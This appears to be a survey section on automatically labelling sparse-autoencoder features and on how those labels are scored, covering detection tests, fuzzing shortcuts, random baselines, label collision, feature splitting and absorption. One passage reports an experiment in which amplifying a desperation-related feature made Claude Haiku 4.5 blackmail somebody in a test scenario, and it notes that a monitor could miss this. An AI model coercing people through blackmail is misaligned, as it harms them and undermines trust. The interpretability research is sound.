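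The pipeline cannot label features that never fire in its sample of text. In the dictionary with 131,000 features for each layer of Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Passages of 32 tokens are also too short to show a pattern that extends over several paragraphs. The detection test now costs about $590 for 100,000 features, nearly thirty times as much as writing the labels. By 2026, Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, let users search more than 50 million features and other directions by the meaning of their labels.

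### One feature with two accurate labels

All these pipelines label a feature by what makes it fire. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, also labelled features by what they make the model more likely to write. Their simplest method needs no text at all. When a feature fires, it adds its decoder direction d to the residual stream, and the model's last step turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token. The method applies that last step to d alone:

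output score of token t = uₜ · Norm(d)

Here uₜ is the vector the model uses to compute token t's score, and Norm is the rescaling it applies just before this step. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and writes a label for them. This calculation ignores effects that pass through later layers. A second method includes them by increasing the feature's activation while the model reads 32 random passages and recording which tokens' scores change most.

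*Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog version of a paper, reports two labels for feature 5635 of a sparse autoencoder for layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B. The words that activate the feature most include "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral" and "opening", and an explainer that saw its top-activating examples labelled it "References to political events and milestones". The tokens it promotes include "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year", and an explainer that saw those tokens gave it a label about measuring time.

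Both labels are broadly accurate. The feature fires on events and makes time words more likely to follow, as in "election year" or "inauguration day". But each label is misleading when used for the wrong purpose. Somebody who turned the feature up after reading the first label would expect more text about politics, but would get more words like "week" and "year". The second label, read alone, might lead somebody to expect the feature to fire on calendars and timetables. The explainers also added details of their own. "Political" doesn't fit a funeral or a race very well, and the list of tokens doesn't establish that the feature concerns scheduling, as the second label suggests.

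Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label for 100 features:

| How the labels were related | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together, as for feature 5635 | 23% |
| The output label was a more general version of the input label | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

A larger test of the labels used about 12,000 features from four models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the output test, a judge saw text written with the feature turned up and text written with each of two random features turned up, and had to pick the text that matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For features in Gemma's residual stream, the judge was right 49% of the time with labels from top-activating examples and about 56% with labels from the feature's own direction. Labels from top-activating examples did better at predicting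 what activates the feature. Combining all the evidence generally worked best, improving on the best single method by 6–10% on both tests for Gemma.

Output labels can also help with features that never fire on the available text. The researchers took 1,850 such "dead" features from Gemma 2 2B and wrote prompts using the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream but only 9% of those in MLP blocks. A start-of-text marker and a single token were enough for most of the features that fired. Such a short prompt shows that a feature can fire, but gives little evidence of when it would fire in ordinary writing.

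### Several labels for one feature

A single label works badly for a polysemantic neuron, because the explainer has to leave out some of its meanings or find a phrase vague enough to cover them all. Since 2025, some researchers have therefore dropped the assumption that each neuron needs only one description. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, divides the passages that activate a neuron into groups D₁ to Dₖ and looks for a separate label for each group:

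best label for group i = the label E with the highest Score(E, Dᵢ)

The score measures how well the label predicts the neuron's activation on passages that the explainer has not seen. Labeling groups of passages separately can recover a meaning that a single label would lose, but we must then decide how many groups to make. For example, we could give the feature that fired on "buffer" and "Buffy" two labels, one for protective barriers and another for a television character. But the feature may be responding only to the letters "buff", in which case a single label about spelling would be more accurate.

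### Labels from the weights

Reading a feature's output from its decoder direction already avoids the need for example texts. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, do the same for its input. If e is the direction that the encoder uses to decide whether the feature should fire, and mₜ is the embedding of token t, then

input score of token t = mₜ · e

A high score means that the token, on its own, tends to switch the feature on. The input and output scores both give lists of tokens that are sometimes easy to interpret without an explainer. The list for one feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B includes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Another feature's list includes "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust", so that feature seems to concern trust in general, whether or not trust is present.

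Liu and Deng counted a list of tokens as coherent if they had similar spellings, had similar embeddings and stood out clearly from the rest of the vocabulary. By this standard, about 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B promote a coherent set of tokens. The exact percentages don't mean much, because they depend on cut-offs that the researchers chose by inspecting features and set at the median for a particular layer. The differences between layers are more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, early features tend to have coherent input lists and late features coherent output lists, so anyone who looked only at outputs would wrongly conclude that most early features have no clear meaning.

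They also checked the lists by switching off 100 coherent features in each layer they tested and measuring the effect on the top token in each feature's list. In 88–100% of cases, the effect was larger than that of switching off a comparable feature without a coherent list. This is good evidence that the lists describe real effects. But a list of single tokens cannot capture a feature that responds to sarcasm or to the structure of an argument, and it gives no information about most of the features in Gemma.

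### Turning a feature's direction into words

The newest method asks a language model to describe a direction inside itself. Earlier versions, which Paulo and colleagues mention, inserted a feature into an ordinary model's activations and asked what a placeholder word meant. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, instead trained models for the task. Their prompt ends with "The target concept is:", and at its last few tokens they add the feature's decoder direction d to the activation h in one layer:

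h′ = h + αn(d ÷ ‖d‖)

The factor n is the average length of the activations at those tokens, and α, normally 0.2, controls how strongly the direction affects the model. The model then completes the sentence without being given any passages or lists of tokens. Meng and colleagues trained the layers after this point on up to 48,000 pairs of features and labels, using Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters.

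The best version, which used the largest model, produced labels that agreed with existing ones for 52% of 1,000 features left out of its training, compared with 1.6% for the same model without this training. On 200 features from the start of the dictionary, which the sparse autoencoder's training had prioritised, agreement was 80.5%. The trained model also worked on a second dictionary for the same layer, so labelling a new dictionary doesn't necessarily require another run through a large body of text. When the researchers inserted two directions at once, one labelled "love and enthusiasm" and the other "coffee and its contexts", the model's output was "love of coffee".

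These results depend heavily on the labels the researchers used for comparison. Before training, they inspected 200 random features from one layer on Neuronpedia. For 155 of them, the top-activating examples had no coherent pattern, and of the other 45, only 23 had an accurate label. The researchers therefore trained and tested the method on features that passed a strict filter. The 52% applies to features that an older method could already label well, so it is little evidence about the majority of features. The judge also accepted a label if it was broader or narrower than the original, or closely associated with it.

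Agreement with older labels also can't show that the new ones are better, although sometimes they are. For example, Neuronpedia labelled one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new method labelled it "forever", the word on which its strongest activation consistently occurred. Other methods use a similar approach to describe a whole activation instead of a single feature.

### Where human judgement remains

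People no longer write most of these labels, but they decide what kind the explainer should write. In their prompt, Paulo and colleagues ask the explainer for a short description, tell it "Do not make lists of possible interpretations", and say that it needn't mention uninformative examples. These instructions make labels easier to read, but they also encourage the explainer to give a single meaning to a feature that may have several, and to ignore passages that don't fit.

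The prompt also includes example answers. In one, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the recommended label describes common idioms in text with positive sentiment. Someone else might have mentioned only the idioms. Choi and colleagues found that one example led to better labels than several, possibly because several made the answers less varied. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that their output labels were sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

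Researchers also choose the length and form of a label. SAEVerbalizer stops after 15 tokens, which is enough for a label such as "forever" but not for a rule with exceptions. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) changes the form, because ordinary sentences can be vague and an explainer may describe similar features in different ways. Its explainer writes in a structured language based on the patterns programmers use to search text. These labels were as accurate as ordinary ones, and shorter and more consistent. People still had to design the language and decide which kinds of pattern it could express.

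Explainers, the language models that write labels, learn their concepts largely from human writing. Training them on earlier labels, as Choi and Meng did, reinforces the same ways of describing things. Labels built from lists of tokens have a similar limit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect them to work poorly for features that track a token's position in the text, because few words describe position naturally. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that some neurons might represent concepts that people have no words for. An explainer shown examples from such a neuron will probably still answer with a familiar phrase, because it is prompted to write one.

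## How labels are tested and what a high score leaves open

Researchers test labels in two main ways. In a detection test, a judge uses only the label to predict which passages activate the feature. In a causal test, they intervene on the feature and check whether the model's output changes as the label implies. Detection tests take fewer resources, and most comparisons of explainers and dictionaries rely on them or on close variants.

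### Detection scoring

The detection score is the share of passages that the judge sorts correctly. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses held-out passages and counts a passage as activating if the feature fires on at least one of its tokens. The label works as a classifier, so the usual classifier measures apply, as *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) points out. Precision is the share of the passages the judge flags as activating that do activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating passages that the judge flags. In a common variant called fuzzing, a program marks some tokens in each passage and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

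Test sets are often balanced. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested each label on 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 random passages that didn't. But most features rarely fire in ordinary text, which greatly lowers precision, the share of passages the judge flags that actually activate the feature. Suppose a judge using a feature's label is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage. Its precision would be 95% on a balanced test, but only about 2% on text where the feature fires on 1 passage in 1,000.

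| | Balanced test | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that activate the feature | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Passages that don't | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Wrongly flagged | 50 | 49,950 |
| Precision | 95% | 1.9% |

The detection score is 95% in both columns, yet in ordinary text only about 2% of the passages the judge flags activate the feature. At least half of its flags would be right only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 1 in 1,000 passages that don't activate the feature. A test with 50 such passages is too small to measure a rate that low. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of them would flag none of the 50 about 60% of the time, although only 9% of its flags in ordinary text would be right.

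Some of these errors may come from the judge rather than the label. They matter a great deal to someone who reads the label as a description of when the feature fires, but less to someone who only wants to choose the better of two labels for one feature.

Random passages are also easy to tell apart from activating ones, so a label can be much too broad and still score well. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's 2023 test used five top-activating passages and five random ones. If 1 passage in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages will contain it, so the mistake would almost never lower the score.

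*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes high recall but low precision as a systematic problem with automatic labels. In an informal check, the researchers had language models turn some of their labels into search patterns, then compared the text the patterns matched with the text that activated the features. About half the labels were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

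A stricter test is to write new passages from the label and see whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature that Neuronpedia had labelled as web development instructions. Passages written from that label did not activate the feature, but passages written from a label about the programming language Dart and some of its software packages activated it strongly. This test catches labels that are too broad but can miss ones that are too narrow, because a label that names only one of a feature's several triggers would pass.

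The 2023 study tested for both mistakes in a sample of 300 of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons, all of which had scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's test. For each label, it used sentences containing words that fitted the label and sentences containing words that activated the neuron. Only 64% of the words that fitted the label activated the neuron, and only 50% of the words that activated the neuron fitted the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired on part of "Philadelphia". These were the best-scoring labels from an early explainer, so the exact error rates are out of date, but tests that use a few random passages have the same weakness with other explainers.

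### Testing what a feature does

The same researchers used interchange interventions as causal tests. They ran the model on one prompt but gave a neuron the activation it has on another. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron encodes the year, giving it the activation from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

They used tasks of this kind for concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations. In each task they intervened on larger and larger groups of neurons, starting with those whose labels for the concept had the highest scores. On most tasks, these groups changed the answer about as often as random groups of the same size. Groups chosen by how closely the neurons' activations followed the relevant words changed it much more often, so suitable neurons existed and choosing by label had missed them. The researchers found no task in which changing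 a single neuron was enough, so part of the problem was also the choice to label individual neurons.

Features from sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave two scores to 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. The input score measures how much the tokens that activate a feature most strongly overlap with the tokens that its decoder direction promotes. The output score measures how much more likely those promoted tokens become when the feature is turned up. Few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 for "primary" but an output score close to zero. Turning it up had no useful effect and eventually made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up made the model write fluently about hair.

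High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones. Features with low output scores were also less useful for changing the model's writing. Leaving them out raised the average score on a benchmark for this task from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. Prompting the model instead scored about 1.07, so the selected features were still far from the best way to control it.

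Even features that activate on the same inputs and promote the same tokens can have different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that fire on the word "green" and promote green-related tokens. When they asked the model for the colour of grass, turning down the first feature changed the answer from green to red, while turning down the second changed nothing. The second feature feeds into later features about hex codes, the numerical codes for colours on web pages. When they asked for the hex code of green, turning that feature down changed the answer to the code for blue. A test on the grass question alone would have missed the second feature's role.

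Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt, and the language model Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be the one. A score of 0 means the model always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| What the model saw for each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
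|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and the later features it feeds into | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the top-activating examples, which are what most explainers see, the model did little better than guessing. The researchers tested only ten groups, which they chose for being hard to tell apart, and they present the work as preliminary. But the problem can have practical consequences. Among several features related to desperation, only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 blackmail somebody in a test scenario when the researchers amplified it. The later features connected to it seemed to be about acting on desperation, while those connected to the other candidates were about discussing it. Someone who chose a feature by its label to monitor the model for such behaviour could easily have chosen the wrong one.

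Causal tests can also make a feature look more important than it is. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a single direction accounts for most of the variation in the middle layers' activations. A sparse autoencoder often rebuilds this direction from several features whose components in other directions cancel out. Switching off one of these features leaves the others' components uncancelled, which makes the model's predictions worse. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that did the most damage when switched off had no counterpart in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start. A causal test supports a label only if the output changes in the particular way the label implies, no matter how large the change is.

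### Labels for untrained networks

If a good score showed that a feature reflects something the model has learned, features from an untrained network should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also released the initial random weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models, on the models before training, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each autoencoder and judge the labels in a fuzzing test.

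In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control, the researchers fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding, and the scores fell almost to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues for a one-layer model.

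The control suggests why a random network can do so well. Outside the control, a word has the same embedding every time it occurs, and random layers preserve much of the difference between words. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find a feature that fires on one word. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature fired on "trainers" in passages about coaches at a tennis club, simulators for practising medical tasks, and running shoes. Its label began "Nouns denoting people who train others". An untrained network cannot have learned anything about coaches, so the explainer supplied that meaning.

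A label like "the word 'trainers'" would still be true of this feature, so detection scores can still be evidence of when a feature fires. The result counts against treating a high average score as evidence that a dictionary has captured what a model learned, which is the only objection Heap and colleagues make. They also found a difference between trained and random models that was not reflected in the scores. In the trained models, features in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, and some of them still had accurate labels. In the random models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens, and labels became less accurate as the variety increased.

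Korznikov and colleagues randomised the sparse autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version, each decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting point throughout training. This version's features had an average detection score of 0.88, against 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. In a causal test, the researchers tried to make Gemma 2 2B place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about the city. The restricted version scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72.

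These numbers look damning, but "close to random" is a weaker restriction than it sounds. The researchers required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between each direction d and its random starting point r. This allows

d = 0.8r + 0.6v

where v is any direction at right angles to r. Training could therefore give d a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any useful direction. Two random directions in this model's residual stream would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder, which decides when each feature fires, was also free to learn, and firing is all that the detection test measures.

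The stricter versions did worse. With random encoder directions that training couldn't change, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on detection, and the score on the causal test fell to 0.64. With fixed random decoder directions, the causal score was 0.56. But in a later layer, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on the causal test, so the test barely distinguished a trained dictionary from a random one. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new kind of dictionary also report the scores of such random versions. This is sensible even if the mildest version is not very random.

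### Scores that don't depend on the label

The way a program builds a test can also give away the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia. In passages that activate the feature, the program marks every token whose activation reaches 30% of the passage's maximum. The other passages have no such tokens, so the program marks a fixed number at random. That number is the average count of tokens with any activation in the activating passages, rounded up. Many tokens have some activation but fall below the 30% threshold, so passages that don't activate the feature get more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in passages that do.

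Someone who knew the fixed number could ignore the label and the text, and answer "yes" whenever a passage had a different number of marks. For 500 features of GPT-2 small, this rule would be right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage, while the language models used as judges were right 83.8% of the time. A second rule, which doesn't require knowing the number in advance, was right 90.2% of the time on another 500 features, while the judges were right 84.4% of the time.

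Chen found a different shortcut in OpenAI's 2023 data, where the score was the correlation between predicted and true activations. A predictor that knows each passage's average activation and predicts that number for every token in the passage would score 0.288 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 using the labels. Much of a good score can therefore come from knowing which passages activate a neuron but not which tokens do, so a label that identifies only the passages is informative, but less so than its score suggests.

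Even if a shortcut exists, judges may not use it. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that the marks didn't reveal the answer, the score of one judge, Llama 3.1 70B, changed by only 0.001. Another judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did seem sensitive to the marks. It was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an activating passage when its middle token was unmarked. Heap and colleagues' control is also evidence against a large effect, since judges that relied on the marks should have scored well there too, unless that test lacked the cue.

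Swapping the labels between features is a more direct check. In most of the activating passages stored on Neuronpedia, the middle token has the highest activation. Chen made new passages for 49 features in which the highest activation could fall anywhere, and had a commercial model called Jev predict the activations. The average correlation was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with swapped labels, so nearly all of the score depended on the content of the label. Jev could still have used the shortcut of predicting each passage's average, but that would have scored only 0.166. Features that scored well on the old passages also tended to score well on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Chen found no evidence that the shortcuts had put features in the wrong order, but that test was weak. When Chen planted a cue in real data, the test did not detect the damage in any of 200 attempts.

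Ordinary detection tests show passages without marks, so the judge has no marks to count. For fuzzing and predicted activations, Chen recommends publishing the judge's score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the label. A judge's score of 0.84 is hard to interpret without knowing that counting marks could have scored 0.97.

### One label for many features

All of these tests evaluate one feature and its label at a time. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, points out that a label may describe its feature correctly but describe many other features equally well. He calls this descriptive collision. It is the reverse of polysemanticity, in which one feature has several meanings.

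McCann analysed 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand for a project on circuits. The experts used only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" appeared 101 times, "plural animate nouns" 36 times and "promotes singular verbs" 25 times. Only 129 features had a unique label.

He measures the loss in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that could equally well go either way. Picking out one of 722 equally likely features takes

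log₂ 722 ≈ 9.50 bits

Once we know the label, only the features that share it remain. If there are c of them, we still need log₂ c bits. That is 0 bits for a label used once and log₂ 101 ≈ 6.66 bits for "plural nouns". A label used c times applies to c of the 722 features, so the average over all features is

remaining uncertainty = Σ (c ÷ 722) × log₂ c ≈ 2.85 bits

where the sum runs over the 235 labels. "Plural nouns" alone contributes (101 ÷ 722) × 6.66 ≈ 0.93 bits, about a third of the total. The information that a label gives about which feature it belongs to is the difference:

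9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits

This is 70% of the maximum. The remaining 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven equally likely features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2).

Detection scoring cannot reveal the problem because it uses only the label and one feature's activations. If two features share a label and fire on the same test passages, they must get the same score. McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score, which compares each feature f with its closest neighbours:

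1. Record which passages in a large sample activate each feature.
2. Find the k features whose activating passages overlap most with those of f.
3. For each such neighbour g, choose m pairs of passages. In each pair, one passage t⁺ activates f but not g, and the other, t⁻, activates g but not f.
4. Give the judge the label of f and ask how likely f is to fire on each passage.
5. Count the share of pairs in which the judge gives t⁺ the higher probability, and average this share over the k neighbours.

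If feature f fires on plural nouns in algebra and feature g on plural nouns in biology, labelling f "plural nouns" fits both "the roots of the equation" and "the cells of the leaf", so the judge should score about 0.5. With the label "plural nouns in algebra", it should score close to 1. McCann suggests testing each feature against eight neighbours, with four pairs per neighbour. That makes 32 pairs per feature, which takes much more computation than a detection test. He has not yet tried the method on real features.

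He also suggests an alternative that takes little compute, which is to divide the detection score by the number of features that share the label. This is a poor measure because a label that scored 0.95 for one of the 101 plural-noun features would drop to 0.009, though it was just as accurate. Rewording it as "nouns in the plural" would restore the 0.95.

Collision may not be a serious problem, because many of the shared labels may be true. The 101 plural-noun features come from 18 combinations of layer and component across two models. A model may well need information about plurals in several layers, and the residual stream carries information forward from one layer to the next, so a dictionary for each layer could easily contain its own plural-noun feature. Adding the layer number to every label would remove much of the collision without adding any information about what the features mean.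 Feature databases already record the model, layer and index number, so labels don't need to be unique.

But location cannot explain everything, because with 101 features in 18 places, at least one place must hold six or more. Ten features labelled "she" all come from a single place, as do nine labelled "he". The experts' notes also record differences that the labels leave out. Among the plural-noun features, one is active in algebra, another in science and code, and another in several languages, while others predict words such as "are" or "were". Their label is true but incomplete, and a longer one could have been more useful.

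The 70% figure probably doesn't apply to whole dictionaries. The most common labels in this collection nearly all concern singular and plural, nouns and verbs, or gender, and a sample concentrated on so few topics will contain many repeats. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide even more, but he didn't measure them. He also argues that ignoring collision inflates reported interpretability by about a third of the bits needed to identify a feature. This counts identifying a feature as part of interpreting it, which it isn't for many purposes.

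Label collision matters most when someone uses a label to draw a conclusion about a particular feature. "The model uses its plural-noun feature to choose the verb" is ambiguous if there are a hundred such features, and Goel and colleagues' two "green" features show that features with similar descriptions can do different things. The discrimination score wouldn't fully solve this because it compares features only by the passages that activate them, so it can't be used to distinguish two features that activate on the same passages but have different effects.

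### Which test supports which claim

*DECODE* (2026) notes that features come with no correct labels to compare against, and that different scores can disagree about the same label. Some disagreement is to be expected because the tests support different claims. A label such as "coffee" can mean that the feature fires on coffee, that it changes the output in ways related to coffee, or that it represents coffee.

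| Test | Claim it supports | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection or fuzzing with random passages | The feature fires when the concept is present | The label may be far too broad |
| New passages written from the label | The feature fires when the concept is present | The feature may also fire on other things |
| Discrimination score | The feature fires on this concept and not on its neighbours' | Features that fire together may have different effects |
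| Turning the feature up or down | The feature changes the output to fit the concept | The effect may depend on the prompt |
| Interchange on a task that requires the concept | The model uses the feature to carry the concept | Other tasks may give other results |

Detection scores support the first claim. Paulo and colleagues' labels scored well above labels assigned at random, and Chen's test with swapped labels also supports it. Judges use the label, and a label that fits tends to score higher than one that doesn't. Detection is therefore a reasonable way to discard bad labels and to choose among several candidates for the same feature, which is what most pipelines use it for. It gives little support to the second claim. Comparing dictionaries by their average scores is also risky without a random baseline.

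No single test establishes the third claim, that a feature represents a concept. The two-part standard that Ronge and colleagues adopted requires evidence of both firing and effect for the same feature. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search for features, measures both. One score measures how well a feature's activation separates passages about a concept from other passages, and another measures how much more of the concept appears in the output when the feature is turned up. But the overall score averages these two with a third score, for how prominent the feature is among all those that fire. A feature with perfect scores for firing and prominence but no effect on the output would still get 67 out of 100.

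## Which parts of a network to label

How readable labels are depends at least as much on the choice of units to label as on later steps, though researchers who test a label usually take the feature as given. In Bricken and colleagues' study, an annotator used the same rubric to score neurons and dictionary entries from the same small model. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for dictionary entries. For about three years, many researchers took results like this to mean that neurons were the wrong unit. In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are much more readable than the field had assumed.

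### The case for dictionaries

Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts each make it fire strongly and if intervening on those activations affects the model's behaviour in ways associated with both. Even with an accurate label, like "academic citations or Korean text", somebody who sees the neuron fire can't tell from the label which of the two is present, and switching the neuron off will affect behaviour associated with both.

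A dictionary can have many more entries than the layer has neurons, so each concept can in principle have its own entry. In a dictionary for a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues found separate entries for concepts such as DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Dictionaries also work in the residual stream, where there are no neurons to label.

Learned dictionaries are particularly good at narrow concepts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons with transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders. A transcoder learns a dictionary that predicts an MLP block's output from its input, instead of reconstructing a single activation. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the neuron and the dictionary entry that best separated texts with the phrase from texts without it. The chosen neurons separated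 the texts almost perfectly. But in the text on which each chosen unit fired most strongly, the dictionary entry was firing on the phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none. Labels as specific as a particular phrase will therefore probably require a dictionary, at least for a model of this kind.

### One concept in two dictionary sizes

However, the entries depend on the size of the dictionary. A concept with one entry in a small dictionary may have two or more in a larger one. Researchers call this feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured it using the first letter of a word as the concept, because there is no doubt about which words begin with L.

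The measure uses a classifier that may look at only k dictionary entries. Its score, F1, combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

If the score jumps when k goes from 1 to 2, the concept has split between two entries. Suppose a text contains 1,000 words beginning with L, 700 in lower case and 300 with a capital. The small dictionary has one entry that fires on all of them, while the large dictionary has one entry for "l" and another for "L". In this simplified example, none of the entries fires on anything else.

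| | Small dictionary | Large dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| L-words that the best entry fires on | 1,000 | 700 |
| F1 with one entry | 1 | 0.82 |
| F1 with two entries | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from the second entry | 0 | 0.18 |

Both dictionaries can have accurate labels. "Words beginning with L" accurately describes the entry in the small dictionary, and "words beginning with lower-case l" accurately describes the main entry in the large one. Neither dictionary is wrong about the model, but they imply different numbers of features for the letter L.

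The answer also depends on how large a jump must be to count. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the usual threshold as a gain of more than 0.03. If all entries have perfect precision, a second entry must cover about 6% of the L-words to pass this threshold. If 4% of L-words were in place names, an entry that fired only on those would not count as a split, even though a person reading the dictionary would find two entries for L-words.

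*A is for Absorption* tested sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 entries from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models. In one comparison, the score for L jumped when the classifier could use a second entry, while the score for N hardly changed. Splitting was more common in sparser dictionaries. So a dictionary may split one letter but not another, and it doesn't describe everything at the same level of detail.

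### General features with gaps

The same paper also describes absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on some instances of its concept because a narrower feature fires instead. Unlike splitting, absorption can make labels false.

The sparsity penalty rewards this. Let **l** be a direction for "begins with L" and **s** a direction for whatever else is specific to the word "lion", with both of length 1 and at right angles. On most L-words the model's activation is **l**, and on "lion" it is **l** + **s**. A dictionary with one entry for each direction must use both on "lion", each at strength 1:

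**l** + **s** = 1 × **l** + 1 × **s**, with a penalty of 2λ

Training could instead find an entry for "lion" that already includes the letter. Its direction is (**l** + **s**) ÷ √2, which also has length 1, so

**l** + **s** = √2 × [(**l** + **s**) ÷ √2], with a penalty of about 1.41λ

The reconstruction is perfect either way, but the second version has a lower sparsity penalty. In that version, the general entry must output 0 on "lion", which is possible with the encoder weights **l** − **s**. These give 1 on an ordinary L-word and 1 − 1 = 0 on "lion". The result is a feature for words beginning with L, except "lion". Its top-activating examples would all begin with L, so neither a person nor a language model reading them would have any reason to mention the exception.

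To measure absorption, researchers first find the direction in the model's activations that represents a word's first letter. They then look for words where the dictionary's main features for that letter fail to activate. *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries, so a larger dictionary, which gives narrower labels, may make the general labels less reliable. This matters most when someone takes an inactive feature as evidence that a concept is absent. For example, a feature labelled "requests about weapons" could miss requests about a particular weapon that has its own feature.

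Splitting and absorption may be avoidable. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that neither appears in their transcoders by default, although some changes to training can produce both.

### No unique dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found evidence against the idea that a dictionary can be a complete list of units that can't be divided further. They combined entries from dictionaries of different sizes, a technique they call stitching, and found that smaller dictionaries were missing information that larger ones had. They also trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, and found that many entries were combinations of entries from a smaller dictionary. An entry for a particular striker, for example, might be roughly the sum of "football", "Brazil" and "famous people".

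Small dictionaries miss some features, and large ones contain features that are combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for a different method or choosing whichever size suits the task. The second suggestion is practical, but it means the researcher's purpose partly determines which features there are to label.

Training the same dictionary twice also gives different entries. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite a finding by Paulo and Belrose that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points, or seeds, learn mostly different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with pairs of transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B. They counted an entry as recurring if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single entry in the other run.

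| Entries in the dictionary | Entries that recur with another seed | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% |

Making the dictionary about thirty times larger roughly doubled the number of entries that recurred across runs. If a million entries were labeled, almost all of the labels would therefore describe entries that another run might not have produced.

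Many of these entries may matter little. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions, while unstable ones have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface forms. The unstable features aren't simply noise, though, because several of them may together cover a part of the activation space that every run finds but divides up differently.

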